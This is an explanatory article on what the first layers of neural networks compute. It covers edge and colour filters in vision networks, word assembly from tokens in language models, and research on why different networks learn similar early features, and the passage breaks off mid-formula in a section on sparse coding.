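# What the first layers compute: edge and colour filters in vision networks, word assembly in language models

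## What counts as the first layer in an image network and in a language model?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, so researchers have to study the trained network to work out what a given layer computes.

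The layers nearest the input have been the easiest place to start studying what a network computes. In networks trained on photographs, the first layer usually learns small filters that respond to edges (Gabor filters, each shaped like a short wave that fades out at both ends) or to one colour against another. In language models, the first few layers join fragments of words into representations of whole words and phrases, a process that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named "de-tokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units*. Any image network or language model might learn to do the same, or the result might depend on the data, the design of the network and the form of the input. Comparing the two is difficult because "first layer" means different things in the two fields.

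### Pixels, filters and convolution

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel is one number that gives its brightness, for example from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a colour image, each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These numbers mean something before any learning takes place, because 0.50 and 0.51 are nearly the same brightness and neighbouring pixels usually show neighbouring parts of the scene.

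A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0, 1 might move along a row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. Over the first three pixels, the sum is −0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0. One step to the right, it is −0.2 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.7. The next step also gives 0.7, and the last gives 0. The filter is a crude edge detector because it gives a large number where dark turns to bright and 0 where the brightness stays level. An edge from bright to dark would give −0.7.

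For a colour image the filter has a weight for each of the three colours at each place in the patch, and the response at position (i, j) is

a(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c)

where x holds the pixel values, w the weights and b a constant, the bias. The sum runs over the rows u and columns v of the patch and over the colours c. Convolution means repeating this sum across the image with the same weights at every position (some networks skip a few pixels between steps). The result is a map of where in the image the pattern occurs. A layer has many filters and produces one such map for each.

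A filter seven pixels wide and seven high has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, while a unit connected to every number in the photograph above would need 150,528. The designer sets the small window and the repetition of weights across the image before training starts, and training only determines the pattern of weights within that window.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it, a term from the study of animal vision. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* cite biological evidence that neurons in the visual cortex also respond to features in a small region. In the first convolutional layer, a unit's receptive field is the size of the filter. Units in deeper layers have larger receptive fields. For example, if two layers use filters three pixels wide, moved one pixel at a time, each unit in the second layer has a receptive field five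 pixels wide.

The first layer of an image network is the first learned linear map applied to the pixels. It is linear because it only multiplies pixel values by learned weights and adds the results. A non-linear step usually follows, often one that replaces negative responses with zero. This definition also covers vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and apply the same learned linear map to each patch.

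### From text to tokens

Text does not come as meaningful numbers, so a language model needs a fixed list of units, called its vocabulary. Whole words work poorly as units because people keep inventing new ones. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this problem in machine translation, where systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and struggled with any name or German compound outside them. The paper adapted byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994.

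The method starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Merges never cross a word boundary. The designer chooses the number of merges, and the final vocabulary contains the starting symbols plus one for each merge. In the toy example of Sennrich and colleagues, the text is "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merges join "r" to the end-of-word mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the word-final "r". These merges can also represent "lower", which is not in the text, as "low" followed by "er".

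Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives "fish" as an example of a token that is a whole word and the "mon" of "salmon" as one that is not. In 2015, Sennrich and colleagues hoped the pieces would carry meaning. Of 100 rare items they drew from their German training text, 56 were compounds, and a translator could have handled most of the 100 part by part. But the merge rule is based only on frequency, and they acknowledged that some of its splits do not produce meaningful parts.

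Two vocabularies can also split the same word in different places. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, mention that the model of Elhage and colleagues received "Libertarian" as "Libert" and "arian", while OpenAI's GPT-2 receives it as "Liber" and "tarian". The first split separates the stem of "liberty" from the ending, while GPT-2's falls one letter earlier, inside the stem.

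A language model receives each token as its position in the vocabulary list. These positions are arbitrary, so token 4,000 has no more in common with token 4,001 than with any other token. The model therefore has to learn all the similarities between tokens. In a photograph, some of the similarity between inputs is already present in the data, because close pixel values are alike.

### Embedding, attention and MLP

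Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give a compact account of how one works. The first component is the embedding table, a large grid of learned numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for the token at hand. In Llama 2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, a row holds 4,096 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on where the token stands in the text:

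x(i) = e(token at i) + p(i)

Many other models leave position out of this sum and bring it in later, inside attention.

The lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's number. In that sense, the embedding table is the first learned linear map in a language model, just as the first convolution is in an image network. But the lookup doesn't combine a token with its neighbours, so the row for "arian" is the same whether "Libert", "veget" or a full stop came before it.

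Elhage and colleagues describe a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and converts the resulting vector directly into a prediction. Because it cannot use any earlier tokens, it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

After the embedding come the blocks, each with an attention part and then an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention part has several heads working in parallel, and every head computes a vector called the query from the current token, plus a key and a value from each token up to and including the current one. For a current token at position i and a token at position j, the head computes

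- a score, s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j), which is large when query and key match;
- a weight, α(i, j), by dividing the scores by the square root of the vectors' length and passing them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive fractions that add up to 1;
- an output, Σ α(i, j) v(j), the sum of the values in those proportions.

A final linear map converts the output into a form that fits the main vector at position i. When the current token is "arian", a head that gives "Libert" a high weight can therefore copy information about "Libert" into the position of "arian". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It typically consists of two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, and it can use information from other tokens only if attention has already copied it to that position.

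Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector at its position, the residual stream, so that after any number of blocks

stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

In a transformer, each part adds its output to a running sum, where it stays unless a later part cancels it. The embedding is also in this sum, so the tenth block can still use it directly. In a plain convolutional network such as AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, the second layer receives only the output of the first layer's filters, and any detail lost there is lost to the whole network. "Starting point" is therefore a looser idea for language than for images, because information in a transformer can reach later blocks without passing through the first.

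### Which layer is first?

The possible meanings differ in what a layer has to work with.

| Candidate for "first layer" | Input | What it can combine |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | Raw pixel values | All pixels in a small fixed window, with the same weights for every image |
| Embedding table | The number of one token | Nothing |
| First transformer block | The embeddings of the text so far | The current token with any earlier one, in proportions that depend on the tokens |
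| First few blocks | The stream, including what earlier blocks have added | Results of earlier combinations |

The embedding table is the counterpart of the first convolution in the order of operations, but the first transformer block is the first layer that can combine neighbouring inputs, as a convolution does. This second match is also rough, because a convolutional filter computes a single weighted sum, while a transformer block contains a softmax and an MLP and can use information from any earlier point in the text the model is processing.

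Claims about word assembly usually concern more than one block. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that they could usually decode the full word from the vector at its last token after three to five blocks, though some words took up to 15. Comparing edge filters with word assembly therefore means comparing one linear map with several blocks.

Papers also differ in whether they count blocks from zero or one, so "Layer 1" can mean the second block or the first. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) starts at zero, so the input to its Layer 0 is the embedding alone and its Layer 1 is the second block. The paper locates the main step of word assembly in Llama 2-7B in this second block. Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, copying internal vectors from a run in which the model had assembled a split word well into a run in which it had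 failed. With pairs of words that differed only in their first fragment, copying any component's output at the last fragment had no effect before Layer 1.

That is a finding about one trained model. The architecture would have allowed the two fragments to interact one block earlier, since Layer 0 also has attention. Kamoda and colleagues use "first layer" to mean the first block of GPT-2, so a reader who matches the two papers by label would mistake two different blocks for the same one. Some software libraries shift the count again by returning a model's internal vectors as a list that starts with the embedding at entry 0. Entry 1 is then the output of the first block, which Busigin and Pinter would call Layer 0. Using the terms "first block" and "second block" avoids the confusion.

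### What it would take to be universal

Universality is the idea that different networks learn the same things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a universal feature as one that "reliably forms across different models and tasks", where a feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to. They begin with the first layer, where they call it widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters, and ask why deeper layers should be any different. They describe their own evidence for deeper layers as anecdotal. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several architectures and in models trained on another collection of photographs.

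"Across different models" can mean several things, depending on what a study changed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial weights and its training data. The initial weights come from a random seed. If a feature returns in networks that differ only in seed, it was not a fluke of one run, but it may still result from the design they share. If it also appears in different architectures, that explanation is less likely, but the feature could still come from the data, because photographs have regularities that any network could pick up. Training on other data tests this possibility.

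The training task is a fourth variable. It hardly matters for the models in Trott's study, which all learn to predict the next token, but one image network may learn to name objects while another learns to fill in missing parts of a picture. Studies often change more than one of these variables at a time. When Olah and colleagues went from ImageNet, a collection sorted by object, to Places365, which is sorted by type of scene, they changed both the images and the task, although both collections consist of photographs. The tokenizer is hard to place among these variables, because two language models with the same architecture and training text receive different inputs if their vocabularies differ.

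Comparing networks also requires deciding what counts as the same feature. The order of filters within a layer is arbitrary, so filter 12 in one network need not match filter 12 in another. For language models, Trott separates several kinds of correspondence, including whether two components do the same job, appear at the same point in training, or sit at the same depth. Trott tested these on attention heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one, the sort of link needed to join two fragments. The tests used Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong attention to the previous token emerged in all of them at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text. The seeds agreed much less on which layer held the heads. Trott measured where the heads attend, which does not establish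 what the model uses them for.

Recent comparisons outside the first layers suggest that the answers will be mixed. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* examined pairs of large vision models and found that a few hundred shared features were typically enough to reproduce 89 to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models in Alibaba's Qwen family used much the same circuit, but models from other families used different internal mechanisms for the same task, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

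A feature that appears in every network examined may still be unnecessary, because training could favour it for being easy to reach when a different feature would have worked as well. To test whether a feature is needed, researchers intervene on the network, for example by setting a component's output to zero (ablation). Busigin and Pinter did this in Llama 2-7B with words that the tokenizer would normally keep whole, such as "table", which they split into "ta" and "ble". In the successful cases, the model's late internal vector for a word split in two had a similarity of 0.95 to its vector for the whole word, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Zeroing the MLP output of the second block at the last fragment reduced the similarity to 0.78.

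So the trained model relies on that MLP, though far from completely. The result cannot show that a language model needs one like it, because every later block in Llama 2-7B learned its weights with that MLP in place, so disabling it afterwards is likely to do some damage. To test whether a network can do without a feature, an experimenter has to withhold it before training starts and see how well the network learns the task.

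## What do the first filters of vision networks detect?

The first layer of an image network applies its weights directly to pixels, so researchers can draw each filter as a small picture. Among all image patches of equal overall strength, the one that looks like the filter produces the largest response. The first layer is therefore much easier to interpret than deeper layers, where the weights multiply the outputs of other filters.

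### From a simple edge filter to a Gabor filter

Stacking three copies of the earlier −1, 0, 1 filter as rows makes a 3×3 pixel filter. On a vertical edge with columns 0, 0 and 1, each row gives 1, for a total of 3. On a uniform patch, the −1 and the 1 cancel in every row. They also cancel on a horizontal edge, because brightness is constant within each row.

| Patch | Rows, from top to bottom | Response |
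|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 | 3 |
| Uniform | 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge | 0 0 1 / 0 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 2 |
| Faint vertical edge | 0 0 0.5 / 0 0 0.5 / 0 0 0.5 | 1.5 |

The filter is built for vertical edges, but it responds more strongly to the diagonal edge than to the faint vertical one. A single filter's response depends on both the angle and the contrast of an edge, so a network needs filters at several orientations to tell the two apart.

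A Gabor filter is a smoother version of this edge detector. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, use a formula equivalent to

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The cosine is a wave, and the exponential is a bell curve that equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further out. Four numbers set the shape:

- The orientation θ is the direction in which the wave runs. The stripes lie at right angles to it, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes.
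- The wavelength λ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next.
- The phase ψ shifts the wave under the bell curve. At 0 degrees there is a bright stripe in the middle with a dark one on each side, which suits a thin line. At −90 degrees the filter is dark on the left of the centre and bright on the right, which suits an edge.
- The width σ determines how many stripes remain visible before the wave fades out.

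Alekseev and Bobe start with a width of about half the wavelength. With λ = 8, σ = 4, θ = 0 and a phase of −90 degrees, the value along the middle row is 0.88 two pixels to the right of the centre, −0.32 at six pixels and 0.04 at ten. The left side has the same values with the opposite sign. So the filter has one strong pair of dark and bright stripes, a faint stripe on either side, and almost nothing beyond that. With a wavelength of 4, the wave takes the values −1, 0 and 1 at three neighbouring pixels, so the hand-made filter is a Gabor filter with a very wide bell curve, cut off after three pixels.

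Neuroscientists use the same function to describe simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges and bars of one orientation. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, call it an established model of these cells. In animals, cells with round receptive fields, which compare a centre with its surroundings, come before the oriented ones. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, point out that convolutional networks, by contrast, typically have oriented filters in their early layers without this progression.

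### AlexNet's 96 filters

AlexNet is the usual historical example. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each has 363 weights. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019), a study of networks with built-in Gabor shapes, describes AlexNet's learned filters as blobs and oriented edges and bars of various sizes. Pictures of these filters made an impression because the training labels named only the objects in the photographs, not edges, and 363 adjustable weights could have formed almost any other pattern, including one with no visible structure.

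Fitting the Gabor function to the learned weights is a stricter test than judging pictures of the filters by eye, because it measures how much of each pattern the function reproduces. Bertoni and colleagues did this for a network trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. Gabor functions could approximate the network's 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, though some filters had other shapes. Their version of the function has eight adjustable numbers (two for the position of the centre, two for the widths, and one each for orientation, frequency, phase and strength), while each filter has 49 weights, so a close fit was not guaranteed.

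Below those 64 filters, Bertoni and colleagues had placed the network's first learned layer, a single filter of 11 × 11 pixels, to imitate the stage of animal vision before the cortex. This filter became round, with its strongest weight in the middle. Its correlation with a standard centre-and-surround function was about 0.94. *LGN-CNN* (2019) compared networks with and without such a one-filter layer and found Gabor shapes in the many-filter layer of both.

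These results suggest that Gabor filters are typical only of first layers with room for many filters. A single oriented filter would miss edges perpendicular to those it detects, as the hand-made filter misses horizontal edges, whereas a round filter responds equally to all orientations.

### The two main groups in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues surveyed InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, in more detail. They sorted the 1,056 units of its first five layers into families, using the weights, the images that activated each unit most, and synthetic images optimised to activate it. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the first-layer filters fell into two families, for lines or edges and for contrasting colours. The researchers also reported that the first convolutional layer of every vision model they had looked at consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast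 units.

This is good evidence that the pattern is common, but it summarises experience rather than a controlled comparison. The researchers drew up the families by hand and called them ad hoc. They suspected that some were real groupings and considered others categories of convenience. The risk of misreading a unit is smallest in the first layer, where the weights are visible as pictures, but someone still has to decide how irregular a filter can be and still count as a Gabor filter.

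That decision is harder for InceptionV1 than for most networks because its filters are less regular. Olah and colleagues called them "messy" and guessed that too little of the gradient had reached the early layers during training, though they said they had no way of knowing whether this was the reason. The gradient is the error signal that training passes backwards from the output to work out how each weight should change, and it can weaken on the way through a deep network. InceptionV1 predated the general use of batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks easier to train.

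They also noticed that Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. The hand-made filter shows why such a pair is useful. It gives −3 on an edge from bright to dark, and the non-linear step after the first layer replaces this with 0, so the edge is lost. A partner with columns of 1, 0 and −1 gives 3 on the same edge. A second-layer unit that adds the two outputs after this step responds with 3 to either kind of edge.

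InceptionV1's second layer contains such units, which Olah and colleagues called complex Gabor detectors. They combine several first-layer filters of similar orientation, including ones with opposite signs, so their response to an edge depends less on its exact position and on which side is dark. The network builds its first shapes from first-layer edge filters in the third layer, where about a quarter of the units detect longer lines and others detect small curves and corners.

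It may also make sense to count parts other than single filters. Gorton (2024) studied the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a mixture of features from a larger set, with only a few active at a time. Gorton's default setting allowed twice as many features as units in the first layer and eight times as many in the fourth and fifth. A percentage of filters, such as the 85%, would not apply to this kind of description because one feature can involve several units.

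### Colour-contrast units

A colour-contrast unit uses the same arithmetic as an edge filter, except that the weights cancel between colours. Suppose the weights at one pixel are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. White (1, 1, 1) gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and every shade of grey also gives 0. Yellow (1, 1, 0) gives 1, and blue (0, 0, 1) gives −1. A filter that repeats these weights over its window, fading towards the rim, measures how yellow or blue a region is, not how bright it is. Drawn as a picture, the filter looks like a coloured blob.

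Harris and colleagues describe both kinds of filter with a physiological term, opponency. A unit is spatially opponent if light in one part of its receptive field excites it and light in another inhibits it. It is spectrally opponent if some wavelengths excite it and others inhibit it.

A filter can be both an edge filter and a colour filter. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have yellow-against-blue weights in its left column, zeros in the middle and the same weights with reversed signs on the right. Uniform yellow gives 0 because the two sides cancel. An edge between black and white also gives 0, because each column gives 0 for black, white and grey. But with yellow on the left and blue on the right, the left and right columns each contribute 1 per row, for a total of 6. This filter detects edges between colours, so it would be hard to assign to either of the two main groups.

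Harris and colleagues note that ZFNet, a close relative of AlexNet, mixes edge and colour information in its first layer and also encodes some colour in its second. In InceptionV1, the early colour-contrast units compare nearly complementary colours, such as blue and yellow. From the fourth layer on, these units often compare a colour with the absence of colour instead.

How a network organises colour also depends on its design. Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 networks across nine settings and classified their units by their responses to test patterns, as a physiologist would, rather than by eye. They varied the depth of the networks and the number of filters in the second layer, which forms a bottleneck when it has few. Shallower networks without a bottleneck learned a complicated, non-linear code for colour. In deeper networks with a tight bottleneck, the bottleneck layer learned a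 simple code that set one colour channel against another. So two networks can both have colour-selective units and still represent colour differently.

### Very small filters

Many convolutional networks use much smaller first-layer filters than AlexNet. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) comments that first-layer filters of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels can learn only simple features such as vertical or horizontal lines and edges. This is a passing comment, not an experimental result, but the size of the filters supports it, since a 3 × 3 window is too small to show a long wave or a gradually fading bell curve.

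The label "Gabor" is also less informative for such filters. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights per colour, and the function that Bertoni and colleagues fitted has eight adjustable numbers, so the function could match a wide range of patterns fairly well. It is safer to call a filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1 an edge detector, and one with columns of −1, 2 and −1 a detector for thin vertical lines. The line detector gives 6 on a bright line in the middle column and 0 on a uniform patch. A network with 3 × 3 filters can still detect broader stripes, but it needs several layers to do so.

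### Image patches in vision transformers

The first layer of a vision transformer, the patch embedding, turns each patch of the image into one vector. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a convolution whose step equals the filter's width, typically 14 or 16 pixels, so each pixel belongs to exactly one patch. A small filter that slides across the image one pixel at a time will at some point be centred on any given edge. A patch filter is applied only once to each patch, wherever the edge falls in it, so an edge detector confined to one corner of the patch would miss an edge in the opposite corner.

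*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, examined the patch filters of a large model with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Each filter had 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 weights. The paper showed the filters' main principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them, rather than individual filters. It said these resemble "plausible basis functions" for the fine structure within a patch, meaning patterns that approximate the patch when added together in different amounts.

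This is weaker evidence than the pictures of AlexNet's filters. Principal components summarise the whole set of filters, and a single filter may mix many components and look like neither an edge nor a blob. The patch embedding also may not need to select particular features. In a common configuration, it maps the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers in a patch to another 768 numbers, so it could in principle pass on everything in the patch in a rearranged form. AlexNet's first layer, by comparison, reduces the 363 numbers in each window to 96.

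Training also affects how patch filters look. Nordström and colleagues plotted filters from two training recipes, DeiT III, which learns from labelled images, and DINOv2, which learns without labels. The DINOv2 filters had more fine, rapidly alternating patterns, while the DeiT III filters were clearer. The recipes differ in more than the use of labels, so the plots don't show which difference is responsible. In the Quick ViT models, the design determines how the filters behave when a patch is mirrored or rotated by a quarter turn, so some of their regularity comes from the design rather than from training.

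*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* suggested that attention heads that focus on nearby patches in the early blocks of a vision transformer might serve a similar function to early convolutional layers. The paper measured the distance across which each head combined information. In the lowest blocks, some heads drew on most of the image, while others stayed close to their own patch. This local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, in which a convolutional network processed the image before the transformer. That difference fits the suggestion, but where a head attends does not show which features it computes.

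*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It traced connections between features inside three vision transformers: a standard ViT, DINOv2, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. In all three, detectors for lines at different angles combined to form curve detectors, much as edge filters do in InceptionV1. In one example, a colour detector in layer 2 influenced an object detector in layer 3. These line and colour detectors were inside the transformer blocks, after the patch embedding. The examples were selected, so they don't provide a figure comparable to the 85% for InceptionV1, and they come from open models, not the image encoders of current commercial systems.

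## Why do different vision networks learn similar first filters?

First-layer filters look alike in many image networks, but it is hard to judge by eye how similar two networks' filters are, especially if one network has more of them. Looking at the filters also doesn't show why they are similar. Edge and colour filters might be the best ones for recognising objects, so that training on this task favours them, or training on photographs might produce them whether or not they help.

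Chowers and Weiss (2022) tried to separate these explanations for convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*. They made numerical comparisons instead of comparing pictures, then trained some networks that could not learn first-layer filters and others that had no real objects to recognise.

### Measuring what a set of filters responds to

Chowers and Weiss computed the principal components of filter-sized patches of the training images and ordered them from strongest to weakest. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so the strongest components change slowly across the patch, while the weakest alternate quickly from pixel to pixel. The order therefore roughly follows spatial frequency, the number of stripes that fit into a given distance.

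The energy profile records how strongly all the filters together respond to each component. For K filters w(k) and a component u(i),

e(i)² = (1/K) Σ (w(k) · u(i))²

where the sum runs over the filters. If a layer had two filters with responses of 3 and −1 to a component, e² would be (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. A 3 × 3 colour filter has 27 weights, so its patches have 27 components and the profile is a list of 27 numbers. Chowers and Weiss compared networks by the correlation between their lists, which is 1 if the two profiles rise and fall in step and about 0 if they are unrelated.

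The researchers trained VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional classifier, on three collections of photographs. These were CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100, and CelebA, which contains faces. For one comparison, they also trained ResNet18, a deeper classifier with a different design.

| Correlation between energy profiles | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
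| VGG11 with different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 with different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 with true labels and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The trained networks responded most to middle frequencies and little to the highest and lowest. Before training, their random weights responded about equally to all frequencies, so the agreement between networks comes from training. Changing the seed or the number of filters made almost no difference to this agreement. Changing the architecture made more difference, but the correlation was still high, at 0.80.

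### Random filters and random labels

A preference for middle frequencies would make sense for recognising objects, because very fine detail in a photograph is often noise, and gradual changes in brightness across the image often come from the lighting. Human vision is also most sensitive to middle frequencies.

Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation by freezing the first layer of several VGG networks at its random starting weights and training only the later layers on CIFAR-10. If recognition depended on the usual profile, these networks should have done worse than fully trained ones. The shallower networks differed somewhat from their fully trained versions, but the deeper ones had almost the same loss and accuracy curves, on both training and held-out test images.

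The sizes involved make this less surprising. A VGG network has 64 first-layer filters, and each window contains only 27 numbers. Sixty-four random weighted sums of those numbers almost certainly preserve all the information in them, at least until the non-linear step, so later layers can still extract what they need. AlexNet's filters reduce each window from 363 numbers to 96, so random filters would lose much more. The experiment shows only that a deep VGG can work without trained first filters on small photographs.

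In a second test, Chowers and Weiss gave the training images random labels. A network can learn these labels by memorising the images, but the images in a class no longer have anything in common, so no filter should be especially good for recognising the class. The energy profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those of networks trained on the true labels, so networks do not need real object categories to develop this profile.

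### A formula for the profile

To find out what does produce it, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one layer of convolutional filters, no non-linear step, and an output that averages the filter responses over the whole image. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error. They assumed that different patches of an image are uncorrelated and that the labels are uncorrelated with each component. If the starting weights are close to zero, the sensitivity to component i after t steps is proportional to

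|1 − (1 − ηλ(i)²)^t| / λ(i)

where η is the step size and λ(i) is the typical strength of component i in the patches.

The formula combines how fast each weight is learned with how large it ends up. At each step, the weight on a component moves a fraction ηλ² of the remaining distance to its final value, so weights on strong components approach their final values much sooner. The final values are larger for weak components. In any finite set of images, the labels correlate slightly with every component by chance, and the typical size of this correlation is proportional to λ. The final weight is the correlation divided by the variance, λ², so its typical size is proportional to 1/λ.

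With a step size of 0.1, the formula gives these values for a strong, a weaker and a very weak component:

| Training steps | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 9.5 |

After 10 steps, the network is about 6.5 times as sensitive to the first component as to the second. After 10,000 steps, it is about a tenth as sensitive to the first as to the second. After 1,000 steps, sensitivity is highest for the middle component, because the strong one has a low final value and the very weak one has barely begun to grow. Chowers and Weiss found this shape in real networks.

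The values for 10,000 steps also show whitening, a rescaling that makes the components of a signal uncorrelated and equally strong. The first component has strength 1 and sensitivity 1, and the second has strength 0.1 and sensitivity 10, so both have strength 1 in the output. The third still reaches only 0.01 × 9.5 = 0.095, so the whitening is partial. Vision scientists had argued decades earlier that the first stages of sight should whiten their input, because neighbouring points of a scene carry much the same information. In the simple network, whitening is not rewarded directly but appears as a by-product of gradient descent.

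Trained networks with all their non-linear operations behaved similarly. In the raw colour values, the correlation between points 10 pixels apart was above 0.5, and random filters left it almost unchanged. Trained filters reduced it to about 0.2, while perfect whitening would have reduced it to zero. The formula's profile had a correlation of about 0.9 with the profiles of five ImageNet networks, 0.94 with that of VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 when trained on CelebA. Its correlation with the profile of random starting weights was 0.1. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that fitted each network best, which makes a good match easier to get.

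Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten equal groups by how much of the fifteenth component each image contained, and used the groups as labels. This made the labels depend on a component, which violated an assumption behind the formula, and the correlation with the random-label profile dropped to about zero. In another experiment, they amplified one component in every patch and kept the original labels. The trained VGG's profile changed as the formula predicted.

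In ordinary image collections, knowing the strength of one component in a patch barely helps identify the object in the picture, and the shared profile therefore depends on this. Chowers and Weiss measured the correlation between component strength and object class in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet classes, and found values close to zero throughout.

### Why the profile does not determine the filters

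An energy profile adds up the squared responses of all the filters, so different sets of filters can have the same profile. For example, in a window of two pixels, one network might have the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each respond to a single pixel. Another might have (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which measure the sum of the pixels and the difference between them, scaled by 0.71. For the pattern (0.6, 0.8), the squared responses are 0.36 and 0.64 in the first network, and 0.98 and 0.02 in the second. Each pair adds up to 1, and the two totals would match for any other pattern too.

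The second pair is a rotation of the first, which is a kind of orthogonal transformation. Chowers and Weiss point out that mixing filters with such a transformation never changes the energy profile. In a larger window, single-pixel detectors, waves that fill the window and suitably chosen random patterns can all have the same flat profile. Mixing the edge filters of a trained VGG in this way could make them look like noise without changing their profile. The correlation of 0.99 between seeds therefore shows that the networks share a sensitivity to frequencies, but not that they share edge detectors. Chowers and Weiss also printed filters from several ImageNet networks side by side, and they look alike, but this is again a comparison by eye.

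The simple network could not have learned a varied set of edge detectors, because every filter in it receives the same update at every step. Each filter ends up as the same learned pattern plus its own random starting weights. Real networks learn filters at many angles, which requires something the formula leaves out.

Whitening also leaves the choice of filters open, because rotating a set of uncorrelated, equally strong signals produces another such set. Correlations between pairs of pixels therefore cannot favour one rotation over another, so the explanation for edge filters has to involve other statistics of photographs.

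### Sparse and independent responses

A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, is completely determined by its means and correlations. After whitening, it looks the same from every direction. If photographs were Gaussian, an edge filter would therefore be no better than a rotated mixture of edge filters.

Photographs contain smooth regions with abrupt boundaries between them. An edge filter barely responds in the smooth regions and responds strongly at a few boundaries, so its output is sparse. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) gives the same reason for expecting mostly small responses from Gabor filters. A mixture of many filters instead responds weakly to many different edges.

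In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparseness to learn patterns from photographs without any labels. In sparse coding, an algorithm describes each patch x as a sum of patterns φ(k) in amounts a(k), and adjusts both to make a quantity such as

|x − Σ a(k) φ(k)|² + β Σ |a(k)|

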